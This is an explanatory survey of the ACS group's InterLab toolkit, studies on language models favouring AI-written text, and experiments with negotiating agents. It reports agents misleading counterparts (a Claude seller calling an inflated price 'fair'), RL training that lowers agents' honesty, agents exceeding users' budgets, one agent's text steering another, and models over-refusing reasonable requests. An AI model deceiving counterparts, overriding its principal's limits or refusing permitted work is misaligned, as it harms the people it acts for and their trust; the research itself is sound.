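# Experiments on interacting language-model agents: the ACS research group and its InterLab toolkit

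## The ACS group's questions and the toolkit it built to study them

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of writing to continue text, one fragment at a time. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that shows it a situation, treats its reply as an action, carries out that action and shows it the result, often over many turns. Most agents act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the agent's principal.

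When two agents interact, each reads what the other writes. Suppose the seller and the buyer of a used car each have an agent negotiate for them. The buyer's agent has to respond to text that the seller's agent wrote to get a better price. Developers train models to be helpful and to follow instructions, which can backfire in this setting. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, made this point to Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a May 2024 podcast interview. If the seller's agent says that the deal is amazing and that the buyer must take it, the buyer's agent should not obey. A test with one model and one user would be unlikely to reveal this weakness.

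The car sale is a mixed-motive situation, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both may gain from a deal, but they want different prices. A change to the deal is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and neither worse off. For example, if the buyer needs the car by Friday and the seller does not care when it goes, moving the handover to Friday is a Pareto improvement. An experimenter can count how often two agents find such improvements.

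Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) in 2022 to work on questions of this sort. The small group belongs to the Center for Theoretical Studies at Charles University, and a nonprofit also supports it. *Natural and artificial intelligence*, the university's short description of the work, names six contributors and lists methods borrowed from fields ranging from information theory to ecology.

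### Many alignment problems, or one

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users want. ACS started from a wider notion, the "alignment interface", which is the boundary between any two systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI model, an AI company and a government, or two governments. Each boundary has its own alignment problem, and researchers commonly study one and ignore the others. This is sensible if the problems barely affect each other. A typical plan of this kind is to align the first very powerful AI with its creators and rely on that AI to solve the remaining problems, including political ones.

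ACS thought there was a good chance that the problems interact strongly. One of its examples was a narrow AI system that is good at modelling and persuading people. Such a system might do exactly what its owner wants and still upset domestic politics and relations between states.

Kulveit gave Filan a slower example. Corporations and states treat people tolerably partly because they need them, since human brains do most of the organisation's thinking. As a corporation moves that thinking to AI, its people lose bargaining power, and it may no longer need to treat them well to function. Kulveit compared this with countries that depend on oil or diamonds, whose rulers need their citizens less and which tend to be less democratic. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are rich in resources but democratic. Kulveit answered that decent institutions probably came first there, and that the mechanism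 should show up as a correlation but need not hold in every country. If the mechanism is real, people could lose out even if each AI in such a corporation followed its instructions exactly.

Much of the founding programme was theory. ACS wanted a mathematics for agents that consist of other agents, such as a firm and its employees, because game theory mostly deals with players on one level. It also wanted to know what "aligned with a person" can mean when the person wants incompatible things, and how to protect human values in an ecosystem of AI services where no single system is strong enough to take over. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a later edited conversation with the language model Claude, Kulveit said a good formalism for agents made of other agents was still missing. It would have to treat the whole and its parts as the same type of object, with goals and beliefs at each level, and be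 able to describe cases such as a corporation gaining agency as its employees lose it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole framing when ACS published it. He considered the interface between developers and one AI "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than every other. He accepted that an employee might sell the code to a rival, and that governments have little idea what is going on. But he thought the skills for handling such problems have almost nothing to do with building a very capable AI that does not kill everyone, which nobody had a plan for. He objected that the diagram of interfaces lets people work on something more solvable and believe that they are contributing to the hard part.

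ACS replied that the root of the disagreement was continuity. As the group read him, Yudkowsky pictures a sharp line between weak systems, which are harmless but can't help with alignment, and strong ones, which could help but will kill us by default. ACS expected mostly gradual change. It thought that with some progress in oversight and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), developers could notice trouble and slow down in time. It also expected politics to become strange well before AI became overwhelming. The most powerful system would remain weaker than the rest of the world combined, which would resist a takeover. ACS concluded that somebody would have to align the ecosystem in such a world.

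The reply leaves much of the objection unanswered. Gradual progress gives people more time and makes it more likely that politics and AI will shape each other before any decisive moment, but the developers' problem could still be by far the hardest. One commenter, who had reacted much as Yudkowsky did, did not consider continuity a crux. Another pointed out that "continuity" covered several separate claims: that models which behave very differently are far apart in the space of possible models, that AI will take off slowly, and that people can build models too weak to threaten humanity's existence but strong enough to help with alignment. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others. ACS conceded that under Yudkowsky's assumptions it would be far more pessimistic about both its own work and everyone's prospects. Experiments on interacting agents would still teach something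 in that case, but they would matter much less.

### Why run experiments

Gavenčiak (2024) publicly announced *InterLab*, the toolkit of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, on 22 January 2024. The software is somewhat older. On its package page, the group asks users to cite it as a 2023 work by Gavenčiak and Ada Böhm. In an earlier package text, the group had promised an announcement for August 2023 and asked early users not to spread the word for a few weeks.

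The announcement listed questions that theory alone was not settling. How can people keep AI systems from amplifying conflict? How will an institution work once AI does its thinking? What happens when AIs talk to each other where people used to? ACS expected experiments with language models to sharpen its intuitions about all of these. It also hoped for useful by-products: safety tests for groups of agents, a better understanding of manipulation and coercion when one side knows more or has more power, and tools that help people negotiate. Experiments are also cheap. Kulveit told Filan that a researcher needs only paid access to somebody else's models, and that many basic questions had no empirical answer yet.

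The programme was based on the hypothesis that a system of agents can be easier to predict than its members. Planners can model the flow of passengers through a city's transit network without knowing why any one passenger is travelling. Societies design some institutions, such as markets and courts, so that the result does not depend too much on who takes part. In Kulveit's example, a lawyer does not need to know what type of coffee the judge likes. Kulveit likened the study of a model's internal circuits to neuroscience and the study of interactions to sociology, which often does not need the details of individual psychology.

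It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Transit forecasts work partly because passengers travel for different reasons and their quirks average out. Agents in a conversation read each other's output, and several may be copies of one model with the same quirks, so their mistakes could accumulate instead of cancelling. A court is predictable because people spent centuries developing its rules. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for well-designed institutions than for an arbitrary collection of agents, and researchers can test it by running the groups and comparing them with their members.

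ACS also warned that researchers might update their models and intuitions too far based on the AI systems of the day. That warning was sound, because the language models of January 2024 are far behind those of late 2026. A finding about how the older models bargained may not hold for newer ones, and someone would need to repeat the experiment to find out.

### One turn of a car sale

ACS designed InterLab around game theory and the partially observable Markov decision process, a formal description of acting without seeing everything. The world's current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that, given these two, earlier history doesn't change the probabilities. The agent can't see the state directly and gets only an observation that depends on it, much as a poker player sees some cards and has to guess at others. It tries to collect as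 much reward as possible over time. When there are several agents, each with its own observations and rewards, the process becomes a game.

InterLab takes its bookkeeping from this theory and leaves the choosing to a language model, which does not work out an optimal strategy. The group recommends a simulated car sale as a starting point for new users. With the toolkit's parts in place, a turn in which the buyer moves goes like this:

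1. The environment, the part of the program that stands for the world, holds the full state of the sale: the car, the instructions from both principals, the messages so far. It gives the buyer's actor ("actor" is InterLab's word for whoever fills a role) a partial observation. This can include the seller's last message and leave out the seller's private instructions.
2. The actor combines the observation with its memory. One kind of memory condenses older events into a summary, so that the text stays within the length a model can read at once. Another kind stores events as lists of numbers that capture their meaning and retrieves those that resemble the present situation.
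3. The actor queries a language model, either for an immediate answer or for written-out reasoning followed by an answer. The query specifies the form of the answer, for instance a record with one field for the message to the seller, one for a price and one for whether the buyer accepts.
4. InterLab parses the reply into that record, which programmers call typed data because each field has a fixed type, such as a number or a yes-or-no value. If the reply does not fit, InterLab asks the model again.
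5. The environment updates the state. It adds the message, closes the sale if the buyer has accepted, and otherwise turns to the seller.

A person can take either role through a web page that InterLab generates from the format of the expected answer, which helps researchers notice when their instructions make no sense. A companion package named treetrace records each conversation in a nested log. The entry for the buyer's turn contains the entry for the actor's decision, which in turn contains every call to the model, with the text sent and received. A researcher who sees the buyer accept a bad offer can open the entries one by one to find the cause. Because there are dozens of conversations, each with many calls, this searching is a large part of the work.

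Typed data lets a program count acceptances over hundreds of sales without anybody reading them. It may also affect the decisions, because a model that has to fill in a form might decide differently from one that answers freely. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group listed this as an open question in its early package text and suggested letting the model answer in ordinary prose, then sending a second, independent query that only extracts the decision. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) followed this procedure in *AI-AI Bias* to test whether models prefer offers written by a language model, and used InterLab to help with the extraction.

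A researcher can also copy and store the environment's state, which permits "what if" experiments. If the seller claims that another buyer is on the way, the researcher can save the state at that point, run the rest of the sale from the copy, then run it again with the claim deleted. Everything before the split is identical, so any difference in how the two sets of sales end is due to either the claim or chance. Because models pick their words partly at random, a fair comparison takes many runs of each branch. The actors' memories need the same treatment, since a buyer who still remembers the deleted claim would spoil the comparison.

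### What ACS proposed, and what it left unbuilt

Along with the toolkit, ACS proposed three experiments for anyone to take up. In the first, two people hand a bargaining problem to their AI assistants. ACS wanted to know whether the assistants find Pareto improvements over what people reach in limited time, whether more capable models do better, and how much an instruction to be aggressive helps. It also asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, makes them better or worse negotiators. Finally, it asked whether an outside observer can recognise a fair negotiation, one free of manipulation.

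Another proposal concerned borderline requests from users. Developers mostly try to train the right reaction into a model in advance, which ACS compared to teaching a person to have infallible moral intuitions. The resulting models are often overcautious and refuse reasonable requests. ACS suggested having several agents debate a doubtful request when it comes in, then decide what a good answer would be and whether the user should have it. In the remaining proposal, argument mapping, agents take the positions in a human disagreement and look for the weak and strong evidence and for the cruxes, the points where a change of mind would settle the disagreement. The test is whether the people involved then understand their dispute better.

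Bargaining is the easiest of these to score because the terms of deals can be compared. Scoring the debate over borderline requests requires someone to decide first which refusals were right, and argument mapping requires human participants.

Two items on InterLab's long roadmap depended on a feature that had missed the 0.4 release, a clean way to specify which actions and tools an agent has at a given moment. ACS hoped to use it to build nested environments, such as rooms within a building on a shared clock, and "meta-scenarios" in which some agents watch others and try to detect manipulation as it happens. The roadmap also included actors that explore many possible continuations of a conversation before choosing a reply. They would make good test subjects for research on manipulation, because an agent that can try out many phrasings will tend to find one that works. ACS also wanted ready-made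 harnesses for turning scenarios into safety tests. It gave classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma a lower priority, on the grounds that they miss most of what goes on in a conversation and that the models of the time played them poorly. ACS had wanted for longer to add actors that decide for themselves when to act. InterLab's actors speak when the environment calls on them, which works better for simulating a car sale than a crowded chat room.

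### What became of the toolkit

InterLab's development stopped early. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interlab* lists seven releases, from 0.3.0 to 0.4.1. Version 0.4.0 introduced the environment module and split off treetrace. Version 0.4.1, still the newest available in October 2026, updated the libraries, documentation and example notebooks, but its release notes include none of the roadmap's larger items.

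In June 2026, the public record of the code repository for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's *InterLab* showed 20 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), 3 forks and 16 open issues. The last code change was more than a year old, and no other package depended on InterLab. These figures were already about six months out of date. The record lists library versions from 2023, including version 0.27 of OpenAI's Python client and version 0.0.235 of LangChain, which connects programs to many companies' models. The LangChain entry is outdated, since Ecosyste.ms reports that InterLab moved to the 0.1 series with its last release. With either version of LangChain, anyone who wanted to run current models through InterLab in late 2026 would probably have to repair the connections first.

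These public figures don't capture ACS's own use of InterLab, which it built primarily for its own experiments. They do suggest that the toolkit fell short of its larger aim of providing a common structure for collaboration. ACS had said that most of InterLab's features were easy to write and that many existed elsewhere, so its value was supposed to come from that common structure, which other people had to adopt. The group was also short of people. Kulveit told Filan in 2024 that it was slightly overstretched, with far more interesting questions than people to work on them.

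ACS promised further posts on the toolkit and on concrete research ideas within weeks to months, but searches found none. Searches for published studies that used InterLab found only the one by Laurito and colleagues. Three of its six authors belong to ACS. Others may well have used the toolkit without citing it. In the Laurito study, a single model reads two descriptions and picks one, so the only published use found does not involve agents talking to each other.

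## Do language models favour offers written by language models?

Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between offers written by people and offers written by language models. They used InterLab only to help extract the models' answers. They released a preprint in July 2024 and a larger version in the journal PNAS in July 2025. The design comes from research on hiring discrimination, in which economists send employers matching applications under different names, such as a Swedish-sounding and an Arab-sounding one, and compare the responses. Laurito and colleagues used no names, so the prose was the only clue to who wrote each offer.

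### The experiment

The experiments used 109 product descriptions from a shopping site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote competing texts. For a product, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features without the sales talk, and the writing model worked from that list. For a paper, the model received everything except the abstract, along with a length limit, because its abstracts otherwise came out two to three times too long. For a film, it received only the title and year and had to use what it had learned in training. The film pairs therefore match least closely, since two summaries of the same plot can mention different events.

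The same five models chose which product a client should pick, which paper deserved the only free place in a literature review, or which film to buy. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order swapped. As a baseline, 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same choices for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing who had written what. They could also answer that they had no preference.

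| Items | Writer of the model text | Models chose the model text | People chose the model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The authors define AI–AI bias as the gap between the last two columns. With GPT-4 as the writer, the gap is 53 points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. With GPT-3.5 as the writer, it disappears for films.

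Judging by the preprint's counts, the reported gap between people and models seems slightly too large. Laurito and colleagues included "no preference" answers in the total for people but left out models' answers that contained no clear choice. People picked GPT-4's abstract in 167 of 279 judgements (60%). Leaving out the 24 undecided answers would raise this to 65%. This difference is a noticeable part of the gap for papers, but the correction hardly matters for products.

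### First-item bias

Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. GPT-4 chose the first film summary 73% of the time, and Llama showed the same tendency with products. Because each pair appears in both orders, this habit favours neither the human nor the AI text, but it pulls the measured preference towards 50%. Suppose a model takes the first option regardless of content in 80% of trials, and in the other 20% judges the texts and picks the AI one nine times in ten. The AI text comes first in half of all trials, so the measured preference for it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, or 58%.

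Laurito and colleagues infer that the true preference may be stronger than they measured. It may be, but the 90% covers only the choices that the model made on content. If the model chooses by order when the two texts seem about equally good, the remaining choices come from pairs in which one text seemed better, and they exaggerate its preference in a typical pair.

The order of the options has a large effect in the study's own data. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) examines the public records of 27 runs that show which position the model chose. In the median run, order decided 40% of the items. Dropping those items changed the share of AI texts chosen by 14.5 percentage points on average. Some runs favoured the first option and others the second. In one run, GPT-3.5 chose the second film summary nine times in ten. Newer models still show this bias. When agents in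 *Advertising to Agents* (2026) chose between tools with identical listings, the first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude favoured the second.

### Does the preference amount to a bias?

The models were choosing between goods, but both texts described the same item, so differences in the prose were no evidence about which offer was better. A model that consistently prefers one listing is either drawing a bad inference from the style or favouring the style itself, which is irrelevant to the task.

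The study needs a human baseline because the AI texts may simply be better written, and good writing may be a real sign of quality. People should also be able to pick up any useful information the style carries, so the rate at which they choose the AI texts serves as an upper limit on how much of the models' preference is legitimate.

This works well for products, because people preferred the human descriptions. The preprint conceded that models might be "superhuman" shoppers who notice signals people miss, but considered a bias more likely. It called the result for papers inconclusive, since an abstract is a sample of the paper's own writing and the models may just write better abstracts. The journal version counts all three experiments as evidence, because the models' preference generally exceeds people's. The preprint's caution seems better justified, since six assistants hired through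 an online job board could easily differ from another six by 12 points, the gap between models and people on films.

The film results also varied between runs. Żatuchin found three runs in which GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries. GPT-3.5 chose the AI text 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, while the number of answers without a clear choice rose from 22 to 94 to 142 out of 500. The study used the last run. In the first, GPT-3.5 chose the AI text less often than people did.

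Zekai Yu, a computer scientist in Hangzhou, raised the quality objection in a letter to PNAS, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025). Yu wrote that the human texts might be less polished, especially if amateurs had written them. Yu also questioned the comparison with discrimination by identity. Nobody told the models who had written the texts, so they may have reacted to superficial regularities of style without recognising AI authorship. And if developers train models to communicate effectively, a preference for such writing might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

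In *Reply to Yu et al*, published alongside the letter, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that shops often hire professionals to write their listings and that academics work hard on their abstracts. They also repeated that their measure counts only the excess over human preference. They conceded that identity was mostly a useful way to understand the design and its implications. The results could equally be a halo effect, in which a characteristic AI style makes the model rate whatever the text describes more highly. They considered this just as mistaken and just as bad for people. They added that if AI text is more "effective" only when the reader is an AI, that is the risk they had set out to study.

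The reply is convincing about the harm, since a lost sale hurts the seller whether style or identity was the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. If models react to style, a human seller can have a model rewrite the listing, but if they react to who they think the author is, an honest label of authorship could change the outcome.

### Style or recognition

The tested models probably could not have recognised AI text reliably. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written a document's prose. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%, so recognition is a more serious possibility for the models of late 2026. Even a model that does badly on this test may respond to cues that it cannot report.

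When passages are explicitly labelled as human or AI, models mostly favour the one labelled human. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, paired passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, with versions by GPT-4. Thirteen models judged which passage fitted the style better. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time, close to chance. With correct labels the figure fell to 29.8%, and with the labels reversed it rose to 64.1%. People also favoured passages labelled as human, but less than half as strongly. A model that suspected a text was AI-written, and treated that suspicion like a label, would discriminate against the text.

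However, models' ratings of authors can differ from their choices between them. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to let the algorithm make predictions even when the human had performed better.

Other evidence fits the halo explanation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared people and models on 30 pairs of answers in which one answer had headings, bullet points and similar formatting. Four of the five models chose the formatted version 17 to 40 points more often than people did. All five models in *Advertising to Agents* favoured sales copy over neutral descriptions of a tool. But sales language can't fully explain the results of the product experiment. The preprint also tested descriptions written from a prompt that left out the product's title and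 the instruction to attract buyers. GPT-4 chose its own descriptions 87% of the time under this prompt and 88% under the original one. The share of choices going to GPT-3.5's descriptions fell more, typically by several points.

### Their own text or any model's

The preprint's title stated that language models "favor their own generated content". This could reflect a preference for AI prose in general or a model's preference for its own prose in particular, which is called self-preference. The study can separate the two because the same five models wrote the offers and chose between them.

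Żatuchin rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid trials and arranged them in a five-by-five grid for each type of item. Each cell holds y<sub>ij</sub>, the share of trials in which chooser j preferred writer i's text to the human one. The analysis splits it up as follows:

y<sub>ij</sub> = μ + a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + γ[i = j] + e<sub>ij</sub>

Here μ is the overall average, a<sub>i</sub> is the appeal of writer i's texts to all choosers, b<sub>j</sub> is chooser j's general preference for AI text, and e<sub>ij</sub> is noise. The bracket equals 1 when writer and chooser are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for a model's own text. In a complete grid, γ equals the average of the five own-model cells minus the average of the other twenty.

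For products those averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 0.013. The premium was −0.010 for papers, +0.054 for films and +0.019 overall. To test whether chance could produce this, Żatuchin shuffled which chooser counted as "self" for each writer. Of the 120 possible assignments, 17 gave a premium at least as large as the real one (p = 0.14). A more conventional regression, which treats every trial as independent, would have made the overall premium look highly significant. That result is misleading because the cells vary about four times as much as random sampling of trials would predict.

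The test had a 97% chance of detecting a self-preference of five percentage points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points, so a self-preference of three points or less may well exist. For films alone, the effect had to be 8.5 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The preference that the models share is far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The study's title in PNAS refers to communications generated by language models, which fits these numbers better than the preprint's title. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the counts are public and anyone can repeat the calculation.

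Familiarity could explain why language models favour one another's writing. Żatuchin cites experiments by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to text they found predictable, whoever had written it. Models trained on similar material would presumably find one another's prose predictable too.

Self-preference may be stronger in newer models. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three models from late 2026 rated 90 unlabelled AI texts on a ten-point scale. GPT-6.1 Sol rated texts from its own developer's model 0.34 points higher than their general quality would predict, and Gemini 4 Argon rated its own developer's texts 0.55 points higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated its own family's texts 0.28 points lower than predicted. These ratings measure writing quality, so they don't show how the models would choose between two products.

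### Newer tests

The five models that Laurito and colleagues tested were obsolete by late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three experiments on current models. The closest evidence comes from related tasks, and some of it also involves older models.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written before AI writing became common and had models replace the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After statistical controls for length, tone and other features, the larger models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries. The bias is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one, so GPT-4o's 82% means it picked its own about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Preferences between different models' summaries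 were weaker and mixed, much as in Żatuchin's analysis.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) also found that models prefer AI summaries of texts to human ones, including summaries by other models and by smaller ones. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge strongly favoured AI-written stories, which did not match human ratings. Results from peer review conflict. AI reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (2025) scored AI-written papers higher, while people who checked 15 of the most extreme pairs preferred the human paper in 57% of cases and the AI paper in 33%. But *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found no significant favouritism towards AI-assisted papers in AI-generated reviews of 60 AI-assisted and 480 human papers from a machine-learning conference. The reviews were more generous than human ones to both groups. The AI-assisted papers were partly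 human work, which may have weakened any effect.

A preference for AI text appears across several tasks and model generations, though Queneau's passages are a clear exception. It remains unknown how strong the preference is when a current model chooses products to buy.

### From one choice to a market

The study tests single choices, which involve very little interaction. The buyer can't ask a question, the seller can't change the pitch, and nothing carries over to the next sale.

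Laurito and colleagues nevertheless draw two economic scenarios from it. In the conservative one, AI systems remain assistants, and companies and institutions use them to sort large numbers of applications, proposals and offers. People then have to pay for AI writing help to be considered fairly, a cost the researchers call a "gate tax". Those who can't or won't pay fall behind, and the expense exists only because the assistants judge badly. The results give this some support, as GPT-4's product descriptions won far more often than GPT-3.5's, so access to a better model gave a bigger advantage. Because the assistants share a preference, one rewrite would also work on many buyers' assistants. Once every seller had made that rewrite, they would all be paying for it without gaining an advantage over each other.

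In the other, more speculative scenario, AI agents, or firms closely integrated with them, trade on their own account and keep the best models to themselves. Their preference for AI-written offers leads them to deal increasingly with one another, and people gradually lose business. The losses could build up, because someone who loses sales has less capital for the next venture and fewer trading partners. This scenario requires both restricted access to good models and a lasting bias, and the experiments test neither.

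How long such a bias would last depends partly on how easily users can correct it. Xu and colleagues told their models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a résumé. The bias fell from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Taking a majority vote between each model and two small models with little bias brought the figure to 30% or less in both cases. Competition could also reduce the bias. The economist Gary Becker argued that employers who discriminate lose out in a perfectly competitive market, although later economic models with more realistic frictions allow discrimination to persist. An assistant that picks the better-written listing over the better product costs its user money, but a user who sees only the final recommendation is unlikely to notice.

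## Agents that negotiate on behalf of people

Other researchers have since run many versions of the bargaining experiment that the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group proposed, mostly with agents haggling over a single price.

An invented example shows what these experiments measure. Alice will pay up to $12,000 for Bob's car, and Bob will accept $10,000 or more. Economists call these limits reservation prices and the $2,000 difference the surplus. If Alice and Bob settle at $10,600, Alice gains $1,400, or 70% of the surplus, and Bob gains $600. If the talks fail, they miss out on the whole surplus.

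Any price between the two limits divides the same $2,000 surplus, and each extra dollar for Bob comes from Alice, so changing the price alone can't produce a Pareto improvement. A common benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, the price at which the product of the two gains is highest. Here it is $11,000, where the product is 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000, compared with 1,400 × 600 = 840,000 at $10,600.

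Now suppose that under the $10,600 deal, Bob hands over the car next week. Having it by Friday is worth $500 to Alice and would cost Bob $100 in inconvenience. If they move the handover to Friday and raise the price to $10,800, Alice gains $1,700 and Bob gains $700. Both are better off than under the original deal, and the surplus grows to $2,400. To find this deal, the agents have to learn or guess what the other side cares about, which that side may prefer to hide.

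### When one side knows more

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had agents bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's bid met or exceeded the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. Depending on the game, both agents, only one, or neither knew the other's reservation price. Agents who weren't given the exact figure knew only the range it fell in. Each of five models played against a copy of itself 80 times per condition.

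At least 97.5% of the negotiations in every condition ended in a deal. This high rate is less impressive because the seller's minimum price was never above the buyer's maximum. For rice, the seller's minimum lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 suited both sides in every game.

More surprisingly, the uninformed side got the larger share of the surplus with all five models. Game theory predicts that an agent who knows both limits will take most of the surplus, since it can make an offer barely good enough to accept.

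| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share | Informed seller's honesty (0–4) | Informed buyer's honesty (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 bought from a seller who knew both limits, it did about as well as Alice did at $10,600. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, with the uninformed agent making a demanding offer and the informed one conceding towards it. Perhaps an agent that doesn't know how little room there is to bargain asks for more.

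GPT-5.2 scored the agents' honesty from each transcript, with access to both sides' limits. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true claims, and 2 means withholding information without misleading. The informed agents averaged close to 1. In one game, a Claude seller with a limit of $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, with credulity scores of 2.25 to 2.69 on a scale where 2 is neutral. When neither side knew the other's limit, most credulity scores fell below 2.

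The informed agents therefore misled their opponents and still got the smaller share. The experiment had no group of honest agents for comparison, so it doesn't show that honesty would have got them a larger share. One of the five tested models also judged the honesty of all five, including its own.

### Training for profit

ACS asked whether training on human ratings makes models better or worse negotiators. Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, with the model's share of the surplus as the reward.

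The training helped the side that received it. A trained buyer pushed the price down by about 45% of the surplus, which would be $900 in Alice's case. A trained seller pushed it up by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller. In one version of the seller's training, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically lost money by trading.

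The researchers also trained one model to play both roles against itself. This favoured sellers, and more talks failed, which destroyed up to 14% of the available surplus. In one condition, sellers gained 15% of the surplus while buyers lost 22%. A company that trains its own negotiator may gain, but if everyone does so, the parties can end up with less in total. It is still unknown whether training on human ratings has a similar effect, and testing this would require comparing the same model before and after such training.

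### The person behind the agent

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found in *Agentic Interactions* that negotiations between people's agents don't all turn out alike, even when the agents run on the same few models. Everyone in their experiment negotiated over the same 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants wrote instructions for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, and could test them in simulation as often as they liked. The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents. Each person's bonus was the average surplus from the two roles divided by 1,000. Since everyone had the same goal, differences in taste should not have affected the results.

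The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who haggled over the car directly. People most often split the surplus evenly, while the agents' results clustered at an even split and at zero, with the rest spread widely.

Some of that spread is chance, but Bronevetsky (2026) reports in *Agentic Interactions*, notes on a talk by Imas, that individual differences between the people who wrote the instructions predicted 73% of the variation. Measured characteristics such as demographics and negotiating experience explained about 17%, and differences between the written instructions explained 63%. These shares overlap because people's characteristics influence what they write. The gender gap found in in-person negotiations reversed when people negotiated through agents.

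Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. But the bonus could not exceed $4, so some of the variation may reflect how much effort people put into their instructions.

### Do stronger models get better deals?

In the same experiment, better models made little difference, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that they had a clear advantage in a market with real goods. In its *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four copies of the market, and in the one whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

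In two of the other copies, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and, as a buyer, paid $2.45 less, while the median price was only $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic notes that these price differences may be overestimated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

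*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports similar results. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), weaker agents in that study paid about 2% more as buyers and lost up to 14% of their profit as sellers. Some agents also exceeded the user's budget, paid more than the retail price or got stuck in endless negotiations. Buyers with large budgets settled early despite instructions to get the lowest price.

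These findings may be compatible with those of Imas and colleagues. A stronger model has an advantage over a weaker one, and the advantage should mostly vanish if both sides upgrade. Detailed instructions may also leave the model less to decide, whereas Project Deal's agents had only a short interview to work from.

### Does toughness help?

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform for testing bargaining agents, and found that feigning desperation raised an agent's payoff by 20% against GPT-4. For newer models, there is an anecdote from Project Deal, where one participant asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. It bought a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling and the same bike for $38 when Haiku was. Haiku, the weaker model, may have been easier to persuade, but a single example is weak evidence.

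Ruthless agents did badly in a large negotiation competition. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes the competition, in which people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated with one another. The final count was over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Warm agents did better than cold ones. An entry called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, reached so few agreements that it struggled to gain much. For example, if an agent gets Alice $1,400 when it reaches a deal but fails to reach one three times in ten, she gains $980 on average, slightly less than the $1,000 she would get from an agent that always secured an even split.

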